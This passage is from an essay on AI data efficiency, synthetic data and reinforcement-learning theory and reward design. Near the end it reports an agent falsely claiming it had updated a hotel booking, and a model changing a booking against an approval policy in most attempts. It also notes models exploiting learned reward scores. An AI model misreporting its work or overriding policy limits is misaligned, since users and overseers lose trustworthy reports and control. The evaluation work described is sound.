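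The reply is evidence against the idea that babies inherit a store of facts, but it doesn't show that what they inherit saves little data. In the example about the rule's form, "the rule is a conjunction" takes one line to write down, and knowing it cut the requirement from a million examples to under 3,000. A genome has room for many such lines. Patel partly concedes this when he credits evolution with the settings, since good settings are a prior.

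People also apply what they have learned since birth to each new task. The LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies and keys by their appearance. When the main visual cues were all hidden at once, people took over twenty minutes to finish, compared with under two minutes on the normal game. Much of their speed on the normal game came from knowing what ladders and keys are for.

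Patel has a better answer to this version of the objection. He argues that even if pretraining only catches a model up with evolution and childhood, new skills should take little extra teaching afterwards. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill for worked examples and marking schemes, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

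His evidence is the job advertisements and revenue of firms that sell such data. It shows what companies buy to make a product reliable enough to sell, which may be far more than a model needs to learn the skill at a basic level. He reports no experiment comparing how a person and a pretrained model perform after the same lessons.

The next objection is that counting words leaves out what a child sees, hears and touches. Estimates that include the senses vary widely. Patel puts a childhood's total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The LessWrong essay uses measurements of nerve cells in the retina to estimate about 300 terabytes from vision alone by the age of 12, some 15 times the information in a leading model's training text. At the essay's own rate of four bits per token, that would be 600 trillion tokens, at least hundreds of times Patel's figure. The result depends almost entirely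 on how one converts signals in the optic nerve into tokens, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

Patel replies, without going into the arithmetic, that people who are blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the missing sensory data can't be what makes people clever. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count, and sign language is a full language that they take in by sight.

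The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong essay, makes the point more carefully. He estimates that over 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people who are born blind or are deafblind are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't depend on the missing senses. This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data explains little of human ability. But some physical experience, which deafblind people also get through touch and movement, may matter more than its volume suggests.

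Another possible reason the human brain learns quickly is its size, since larger models need less data. The brain has 100 trillion or more connections between its nerve cells, while Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. But Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about ten.

The derivation above confirms his arithmetic, and the corrected constants slightly strengthen his point. Multiplying 8.5 by the 5.17 from ensembles gives only about 44, even though this counts some of the benefit of size twice.

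Patel does establish that adding weights to current models won't bring the amount of text they need down to a human level. But he goes too far in concluding that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula compares models at equal loss on predicting web text, and people are poor at that task. According to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better at it than people by 2022. Nobody knows where a person with 200 million tokens of experience would fall on the curve. The formula also comes from models with at most about 16 billion weights, so applying it to something the size of a brain is a long extrapolation.

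The remaining objection is that a fair comparison might count only the examples of a new task that a model needs after pretraining, just as we count only those an adult needs after childhood. This objection bears most directly on the claim, and Patel's essay does not answer it. The LessWrong essay observes that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once, and follow a project's local conventions within a session. By this measure, a model learning in context needs about as few examples as a person does.

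These observations come from everyday use, with no count of failures. The controlled evidence from CL-bench is less favorable, since even the best model failed most of the tasks. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores it. So nobody has yet established that models learn new tasks as well as people do.

Patel himself doesn't think the gap keeps AI from being useful. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient". For common office tasks, firms can collect the examples in advance. He sees a difficulty with work that regularly produces problems far from anything in the training data, which he thinks includes software engineering. On this view, the data premise is true of building a model, but it counts against open-ended action only to the extent that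 the necessary examples can't be collected beforehand.

### Training on a child's share of words

Another approach is to give a model no more language than a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, limits training data to under 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13, or to under 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round, which keeps both limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

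The competition's results are weaker evidence about children than its name implies. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that entrants compete on specific tests of syntax, so a high score shows a command of grammar, not a teenager's general competence. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the training text in the first round resembled what children encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The LessWrong essay notes that entrants gained little from putting simpler texts first, although many people suspect that children learn quickly because adults start them on simple language.

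*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, the result depends mainly on the network's built-in tendencies, which come from its design, training algorithm and starting weights. The bound would lead us to expect this, since the prior largely determines the result when examples are few. A model's failure at this scale would therefore show only that its own tendencies were unsuitable, not that 100 million words are too few for any learning program.

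Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, which happens to equal Patel's figure for a person. They used ordinary web text and didn't try to imitate a childhood. Their best ensemble beat the best conventionally trained model by 9% on average over three sets of elementary questions, mostly about school science and everyday physical situations. They chose these sets because models this small can make some progress on them. A great deal of computing and careful settings improved the results, but the ensemble remained at a beginner's level, far short of what a person gets from the same amount of language.

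Their ensemble also had to train on the same text many times. Byrnes objects to counting that as human-like efficiency, since people generally don't take in anything new while they replay a memory. The distinction between new and repeated text doesn't matter to a company that is short of text, but it does matter in a comparison with people, because replaying memories takes up part of a human lifetime.

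### How much human text is left

If developers need more text for each generation of models, they may run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of 2024 continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they heavily overtrained their models.

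That estimate revised the same group's 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* attributes the later date to new techniques, including training on the same sources several times. The revision is a reason to treat the current date with caution, though the limit is real. Kim and colleagues report that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

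A rough calculation gives a similar date. If developers divide extra computing evenly between larger models and more text, a fourfold increase in computing doubles the text they use. The largest open corpus has 40 trillion tokens, so three doublings from there take them past 300 trillion.

Repeating text during training makes a limited supply go a little further. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Beyond that the benefit fades, and Kim and colleagues found that loss eventually rises under the usual settings.

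Training on synthetic data, which is text generated by a program, can improve a model further. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights, had it write new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The second model was clearly better than the first. This is surprising, because the generated text can't contain any information about the world that the first model didn't get from the original. The second model probably improved because learning from another model's output has an effect similar to averaging the two models. Including the original text was essential, since other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text.

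Yang and colleagues (2025), whose work the LessWrong essay describes, found pairs of related texts in a corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to generate new documents for the whole corpus. Training on the enlarged corpus improved models' question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more real text would have.

Generated training data can help even if it doesn't resemble language and contains no facts. The essay also reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, so that it had to infer each rule to predict the next state. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from scratch. Training on the grids seems to give the network a better prior, with a tendency to infer rules and track them over many steps.

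Synthetic data can replace some of the text that a model needs to learn structure or to see the same idea put in several ways, but not observations that nobody has made. Bryant and Liu mention medical images, which need an expert's label, and physical simulations, where each example takes a lot of computation. Generated data adds new information only when something outside the model checks it, for example when a computer runs a generated program and keeps it if it works. Patel describes reinforcement learning as synthetic data generation of this kind, in which developers use computing power to generate many attempts and find the few worth learning from.

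## Why reinforcement learning needs a reward, many attempts and a good starting point

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, many attempts, and a model that succeeds at least occasionally, because developers can pick out attempts worth learning from only if some succeed. A task in the open world may offer none of these, which seems like good evidence that training cannot reach open-ended action. But pretraining has helped, mostly by giving developers a model that sometimes succeeds, and a better starting model also greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

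### States, actions and rewards

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the standard definitions. An agent, the program that learns, makes a series of decisions. At decision t it observes a state S_t, chooses an action A_t and receives a reward R_t, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the horizon H is the number of decisions in an episode. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

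$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+R_2+\cdots+R_H\right]$$

The average runs over episodes that begin in state s and follow the policy π.

In a phone app that supports someone's health, the state might include the person's heart rate and how stressed they say they are. The app can send a message or stay silent, and the reward could be a medical measurement that doctors want to raise. If the app has no fixed end date, its designers can multiply the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), where γ is slightly below 1. This has the same effect as a constant chance of stopping after each step, and it gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

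*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the horizon is the maximum length of the response. Training needs no simulator, because the next state is the old text plus one token. The reward usually arrives once, when a program checks the finished response. Many researchers therefore treat the whole response as a single action, which reduces the problem to one decision.

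### How a model learns from a score

In supervised learning the label determines which way to move each weight. Reinforcement learning has no label, so it needs another source of direction. The classic answer is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe as the basis of two widely used methods, PPO and GRPO. For a single prompt x, the average reward is the sum over all responses y of π(y | x) r(x, y). The slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, so the slope of the average reward J is

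$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

This is an average over the model's own responses, so a training program can estimate it by sampling responses. Each sampled response is treated like a correct answer in supervised learning, but weighted by its reward. The formula does not include the slope of r, so the reward can come from anything that produces a number, such as a software test, a game or a human judge.

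GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, adds a comparison between attempts. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checking program gives each response a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
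4. It adjusts the weights so that every token in a response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a response with a negative one becomes less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to new prompts.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a maths problem and two are right. With rewards of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the right responses get 1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58. Suppose also that a single weight θ controls the chance of a right answer, which is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at 25%. The slope of the log probability with respect to θ is then 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Multiplying each response's slope by its advantage and averaging over the eight responses gives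 0.433. With a step size of 1, θ rises by 0.433 and the chance of a right answer goes from 25% to 34%.

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight are all wrong. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong.

Many attempts are also necessary because the reward applies to the response as a whole. A successful response may contain a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and the update makes those tokens more probable along with the useful ones. Over many attempts, the useful tokens appear more often in successes than in failures, and the updates to the accidental ones roughly cancel out.

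Two restraints usually accompany the update. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, limits how far one batch of attempts can push the probabilities. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually the one that training started from. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where D_KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and β sets the strength of the penalty. Clay and colleagues explain that it helps to preserve fluent language and to stop the model from earning reward in ways that nobody intended.

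### The cost of learning from nothing

Suppose a program has to open a lock by setting ten dials one after another. Each dial has ten positions, and the lock either opens at the end or doesn't. Random guessing succeeds once in 10^10 attempts on average. At a thousand attempts per second, this takes almost four months, and with twenty dials it would take about three billion years. If each dial clicked when it reached the right position, random guessing would need about ten tries per dial, or a hundred in all. Without clicks, it needs far more because the program gets no feedback on any single dial until all of them are right.

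We can express the same problem in bits, the standard unit of information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% it is about 0.08 bits, and for the untrained guesser at the lock it is about 3.5 billionths of a bit. The full combination contains 33 bits, so collecting them at that rate takes roughly 10^10 attempts, in agreement with the direct count. Supervised learning would provide all 33 bits in one example, by showing the program the combination.

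Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide. If a model's success rate is p, a correct label provides −log₂ p bits. At a success rate of 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as a pass/fail reward provides. A model may also have to write tens of thousands of tokens to earn one reward, whereas pretraining provides a signal on every token. Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. On that assumption, a model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would spend nearly all of its training at success rates where the reward carries almost no information.

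Bits measure how surprising a signal is, not its value. Patel grants that the information in a reward bears directly on the task, while much of what a model could learn from the web is of no use for it. He also points out that people learn from more than the outcome. An entrepreneur whose company fails has learned far more than that it failed, because she watched what happened along the way. Training that uses only a final pass or fail discards such observations. The arithmetic describes this common way of training, and other methods could extract more from the same episode.

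### What the game-playing systems had

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning started from scratch and needed a very large number of attempts. Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, reviewed three of them in *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games to imitate, and OpenAI's bots learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against themselves.

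Kurenkov reports that AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to reach a rating of zero on DeepMind's scale, a level he thought most people could manage almost at once. The Dota bots needed thousands of years' worth of play, on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. DQN took far more practice than a person to get good at the games it mastered, and it made no progress in others. One of its failures was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points.

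All three systems had a program that could run the game quickly, as often as necessary, and keep an exact score. Kurenkov called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem". It has an enormous number of positions, but nothing in it is hidden or left to chance, and a computer can simulate and score it with little computation. Dota is harder in almost all these respects, since players see only part of the map and act continuously, but a computer can still run thousands of games at once.

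AlphaGo Zero learned Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, even though Go has vastly more possible games than the lock has combinations. Self-play is part of the reason it could learn this way. A beginner playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result provides close to a full bit of information from the start, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The lock has no easier version to start on. Another reason is that Go positions resemble one another, so a network can apply what it learned in one game to the next.

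The original AlphaGo learned from human games first and then improved through reinforcement learning. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a victory to take at least another ten years.

### Where there is no simulator

Gazi and colleagues find that the successes of reinforcement learning with large neural networks commonly share two features. The agent could practise at length in the real environment or an accurate simulator, and the environment hardly changed afterwards. They give the example of an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes were harmless, and then raced with fixed weights. Its opponents varied, but the cars, the controls and the aim of the race stayed the same.

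The survey concentrates on settings that lack one or both features, mostly because they involve people: health apps, tutoring software, recommender systems, online marketplaces and robots that work alongside humans. A health app that sends messages at bad moments may annoy users into deleting it, and it then gets no more data from them. If it makes two decisions a day for three months, it receives about 180 rewards from each person. Data from earlier users are of limited help because people differ, and habits and devices change within a few years.

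This supports the claim in its original form, since an agent that starts from nothing and needs millions of episodes can't learn from 180. But Gazi and colleagues also cite recent clinical trials in which reinforcement learning showed promise for tailoring such messages. The agent has few options there, often just whether to send a message now, and a problem with two actions and quick feedback doesn't need millions of episodes. So the lack of a simulator does the most harm when the task is also long and the agent starts with no knowledge.

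### Starting from a pretrained model

Kurenkov compared learning from scratch to playing a board game after a friend has explained which moves are legal but not the aim. He argued that nobody would learn a game that way and that programs shouldn't have to either. He wanted agents to begin with experience and instructions. A pretrained language model can begin with both, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text about how people solve problems and can take a description of the task as input.

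If a model already has a 90% chance of making the right choice at each of the lock's ten steps, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and opens the lock after about three attempts on average. Each attempt then provides 0.93 bits of information, close to the maximum.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Average attempts, 10 steps | Average attempts, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
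| 10% (blind guessing) | 10 billion | 10^100 |
| 50% | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 90% | 2.9 | about 37,600 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

For reinforcement learning, this is the main answer to the claim. The game-playing systems needed huge numbers of attempts because they started without relevant knowledge, and a model that already has such knowledge doesn't need as many. The last column shows the limits of this answer. A 90% chance of success per step is excellent for a short task but poor for a long one, which matters for tasks that take weeks or months. The table also assumes that mistakes are independent and final, whereas a good model often corrects its mistakes.

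### What theory says about the starting point

Researchers call the property that matters here coverage: how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a ratio. Let π* be the best policy once the penalty for drifting from π_ref is taken into account. Then

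$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

C_cov is roughly the number of responses needed to get a good one, so a smaller value is better. If the best policy always opens the lock, C_cov is 2.9 for the model with a 90% chance per step and 10^10 for the blind guesser.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm in their framework can avoid this cost. Unless it scores a sizeable share of all possible responses, the number of responses it draws from the model must be at least of the order of

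$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term is a ceiling, because the penalty limits how far the best policy can be from the reference. With R_max at 1 and β at 0.05, the ceiling is about 485 million, which is too high to help much. The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many, much like the lock. An algorithm can either search blindly through settings of the model's weights or keep drawing responses until the good one appears.

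Foster and colleagues describe algorithms that need only a moderate number of scores even when coverage is poor, because they choose which responses to have scored. This helps when scores come from human experts, whose time costs more than computing. The algorithms still have to draw the responses, so poor coverage increases the computation they need. Standard methods that score whatever the model produces can need both more scores and more computation.

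The result covers only a simplified class of models, in which training adjusts one layer on top of fixed features. It also applies only to the hardest problems, and some problems have structure that makes the search easier. Foster and colleagues show that for one such class of problems, an algorithm can work step by step, so that the computation needed depends on coverage of each token instead of the whole response. The lock isn't in that class, because it gives no clue to the combination until the last dial is set.

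Whether pretraining produces good coverage is a separate matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that depends on how many attempts N one can afford:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here π is a source of good responses and π̂ is the pretrained model. The formula gives the share of cases in which the source is at least N times as likely as the model to produce the response, so a low value is again good. Suppose the source always gives the one right answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2 on 70% of questions and 0.001 on the rest. The ratios are 5 and 1,000, so Cov_100 is 30%. With a hundred attempts at each question, the model will almost certainly solve any question in the first group but only about a tenth of those in the second.

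Chen and colleagues prove that a low value of their coverage measure is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that draws N responses and keeps the best, to work. They also prove that next-token prediction lowers this value as the amount of training text grows, and does so faster than it improves the model's fit to whole responses. Over a long response, small errors in probability add up in the loss, even if the model would still produce a good response within a few tries. In one of their experiments, on a graph reasoning task, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

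This explains how training a model only to predict text can prepare it for tasks that nobody specified. But the theorem assumes that the model class can represent the source of the text exactly. The theorem also helps with a new task only if the text contains good responses to that task with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues assume it does, but this isn't guaranteed for a job unlike anything people have written about. For GRPO, unlike Best-of-N, they report only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

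### Experiments with and without coverage

Clay and colleagues tested the idea directly by changing how likely models were to succeed before reinforcement learning began. The task was to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They raised its probability in some copies of each model with supervised training, lowered it to nearly zero in others, and left a third set unchanged. All copies then received the same reinforcement learning, with a sparse reward that depended on producing the complete quotation.

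| Model | Unmodified: before and after RL | Raised first: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

The copies with lowered probability stayed at zero in every case. Size didn't make up for poor coverage, since the largest unmodified model never produced the quotation and learned nothing.

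Training worked much better with a dense reward, which gives partial credit. When Clay and colleagues scored each response by how many single-character or single-word edits separated it from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to nearly 50%. They also tested a model on one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. It reached 10.2% with a pass/fail reward and 92.2% when a second model gave credit for each of five intermediate results.

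In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense rewards helped models that started with success rates of 0.5% and 3.9%. Those rates are low but not vanishing, so the results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that dense rewards can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. When they first pushed the chance of solving the maths problem to zero, the dense reward led the model through some intermediate steps and raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model never reached the right answer. The scoring also depended on someone who already knew the solution and could divide it into steps. For open-ended work, writing such a score can be as hard as doing the task.

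A pass/fail reward was enough for the quotation, which started at 3.5% coverage, but not for the maths problem, which started at 3.9%. So even in such simple experiments, starting coverage alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### Losing coverage during training

One reason may be that coverage changes during training. Huang and colleagues measure it as the expected number of tries before the model gives an optimal response, averaged over prompts. By this measure, the prepared model at the lock scores 2.9. They construct a case in which this number is at most 6 at the start. REINFORCE then steadily increases the average reward, but the probability of the optimal response becomes exponentially small, and recovering from there takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It occurs even if the training program computes every slope exactly, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause.

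Reward and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 15% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.9) 60% of the time, and one of a hundred worthless answers (reward 0) the rest of the time. Each answer has its own weight, as in Huang and colleagues' construction. The size of each answer's update depends on how often the model gives it, so the decent answer's weight increases more than the best answer's. After one step with a step size of 1, the probability of the decent answer rises to 62.6% and that of the best answer falls to 14.5%, even though the average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.71.

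The usual penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this loss of coverage. A strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, and a weak one takes effect only after coverage has collapsed. Huang and colleagues propose training for a while under a strong penalty, making the current model the new reference for the penalty, and repeating. They prove that several versions of this method preserve coverage in models with fixed features. DeepSeek and other developers had already used such resets.

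The proof concerns one artificial problem, so it is unclear how often the collapse happens in real training. The proof also relies on graded rewards. With a single prompt and a pass/fail reward, the average reward equals the probability of an optimal response, so one can't rise while the other falls. Partial credit can help a model reach a solution it rarely finds, as in Clay and colleagues' experiments, but it can also leave the model stuck on a merely decent answer.

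### New abilities or sharper old ones

If reinforcement learning depends so much on what a model can already do, it may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Yue and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had enough attempts.

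Such a result would mean that training had made the model more reliable but able to solve fewer problems, as a made-up example with two problems shows. Before training, the model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Afterwards it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem in at least one of 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

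Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small set of maths prompts and found that it depends on the starting model. After similar training, OLMo, a model from another family, fell from 86% to about 32% on school-level maths problems. Random rewards on a narrow set of prompts seem to reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, whether that helps or hurts its accuracy.

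Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, dispute the general conclusion. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at various stages. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on school-level maths from about 2% to 18%. Pass@32 also rose, so the model was solving problems that it had previously rarely solved in 32 attempts. The narrowing appeared only when supervised training on worked solutions came first, as it usually does. The researchers suspect that the supervised stage, which teaches one way of solving each problem, limits later exploration.

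Their evidence weakens the view that narrowing is inherent in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. Thirty-two attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, and the reported figures exclude some runs on the earliest copies that failed to improve. The results also support the view that coverage matters, since a copy's pass@k before training predicted its results afterwards well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains on harder problems much more than making the model four times larger did.

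Qu argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. In her experiment, three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. They could do each almost perfectly, but they failed all 9,600 attempts at test problems that required two to four operations in a row. Reinforcement learning then did nothing for two of the models but brought the third, Gemma, to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to begin.

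A hundred worked examples of combined operations helped the other two as well. Qwen3-1.7B then solved 6.4% of the test problems on one attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 45% and 48%. The second increase matters more, because sharpening alone would have left the share of problems solved within 64 attempts about the same. Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose design Qu adapted, had also found that models can learn to combine skills they had previously practised only separately. These are toy tasks with an exact check at every step, so the results show that such learning is possible, but not how common it is.

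Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so in the strictest sense any response that training makes more likely was already there. By that standard, a program that learned to open the lock after 10^10 blind attempts would only have sharpened an old ability. A more useful test is whether the model could have produced the response in a practical number of attempts before training. By this test, the experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model does, by combining skills it has or by building on partial credit. In none of them did a model learn from rewards it never received. A model may therefore be able to learn a task that nobody has done before, but someone has to make early successes possible through pretraining, a few demonstrations or an easier version of the task.

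## Training on tasks that have no simple right answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to compute for a sum or a game of chess. It is harder to compute for a web page, a research report or a legal argument, because each can be good in many ways and no answer key covers them all. Developers have responded by accepting looser kinds of reward, which cover more tasks but are wrong more often.

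| Reward | Who defines success | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and checked answers | Whoever writes the tests or the answer key | Writing them; each check is then nearly free | Faulty work passes if no test covers the fault |
| Preference model | People who compare pairs of answers | Many human comparisons | The model favours whatever impresses the raters |
| Rubric scored by a model | Experts, or a model that follows their rules | A list for every task and a judge's verdict on every attempt | The list omits something, or the judge misreads the work |
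| Outcome in the world | Customers, courts or markets | Time, and the real consequences of each attempt | Luck and other people's actions hide the effect |

### From exact checks to real outcomes

A unit test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Writing good tests takes skill, but the same tests can then score any number of attempts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, and that preparation such as writing tests makes checking easier still.

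Exact checks can cover much ordinary office work. Microsoft describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, although the special-requests field was still empty. A grader that read only the reply might have passed the agent. Microsoft's test environment, ThinkingBox, inspects the records the agent leaves behind.

The same inspection can supply a reward. *ThinkingBox* (2026), by Microsoft's Tuhin Kundu and Mirco Milletari, describes a request to change a $1,450 booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. Across a benchmark of 507 tasks, the number it completed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but the trained model still failed at least once on about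 four in five tasks.

Preference models are for work that people can judge but can't easily define. Raters see two answers and choose the better one, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score r that predicts the choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the same curve as in the spam filter. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A, and a gap of two points predicts 88%. The score then serves as the reward, so nobody has to explain what makes an answer good. But the score is only an estimate, and is least reliable for answers unlike those the raters saw, which reinforcement learning may well produce. According to mesuvash's *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned score for its reasoning model R1 because it feared the model would learn to exploit the score.

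A rubric states the standard as an explicit list of requirements, which a judge, usually another language model, checks one by one. The requirements can be specific even when the task as a whole is open-ended. *QUEST* (2026) uses trees of such requirements to create training tasks for agents that research a question and write a report with citations.

Training on real-world outcomes needs no written standard. Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the code editor Cursor improves its autocomplete by learning which suggested edits its users accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. Few other outcomes are as quick or as plentiful. At the other extreme, Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

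### From a request to a score

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build small web applications and scored its work with rubrics. One example is a request for a poker quiz that deals five cards, has the player name the hand, and shows whether the answer is right. The quiz should have three levels of difficulty, with "common hands" on the easiest and "rare or ambiguous hands" on the hardest. It should also track the player's accuracy and display a chart of odds. The request leaves the design open and doesn't specify which hands count as ambiguous.

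Their system turns such a request into a reward as follows:

1. A language model, following rules that people wrote, expands the request wherever a missing detail could lead to very different apps. The model under training sees the expanded version too, so hidden requirements can't lower its score.
2. The language model breaks the request into items that can fail separately. The poker quiz has 17, of which five concern the page when it loads and twelve concern its behaviour in use. One item says that the player fails the round when the timer runs out.
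3. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the finished app's code and reports which items it violates and how badly.
4. A program converts the report into a number. Broken code earns 0, and code that looks valid but can't run earns 0.1. A working app earns

$$R=0.2+0.8\,(1-P)$$

where P is the sum of the penalties for its violations, capped just below 1.

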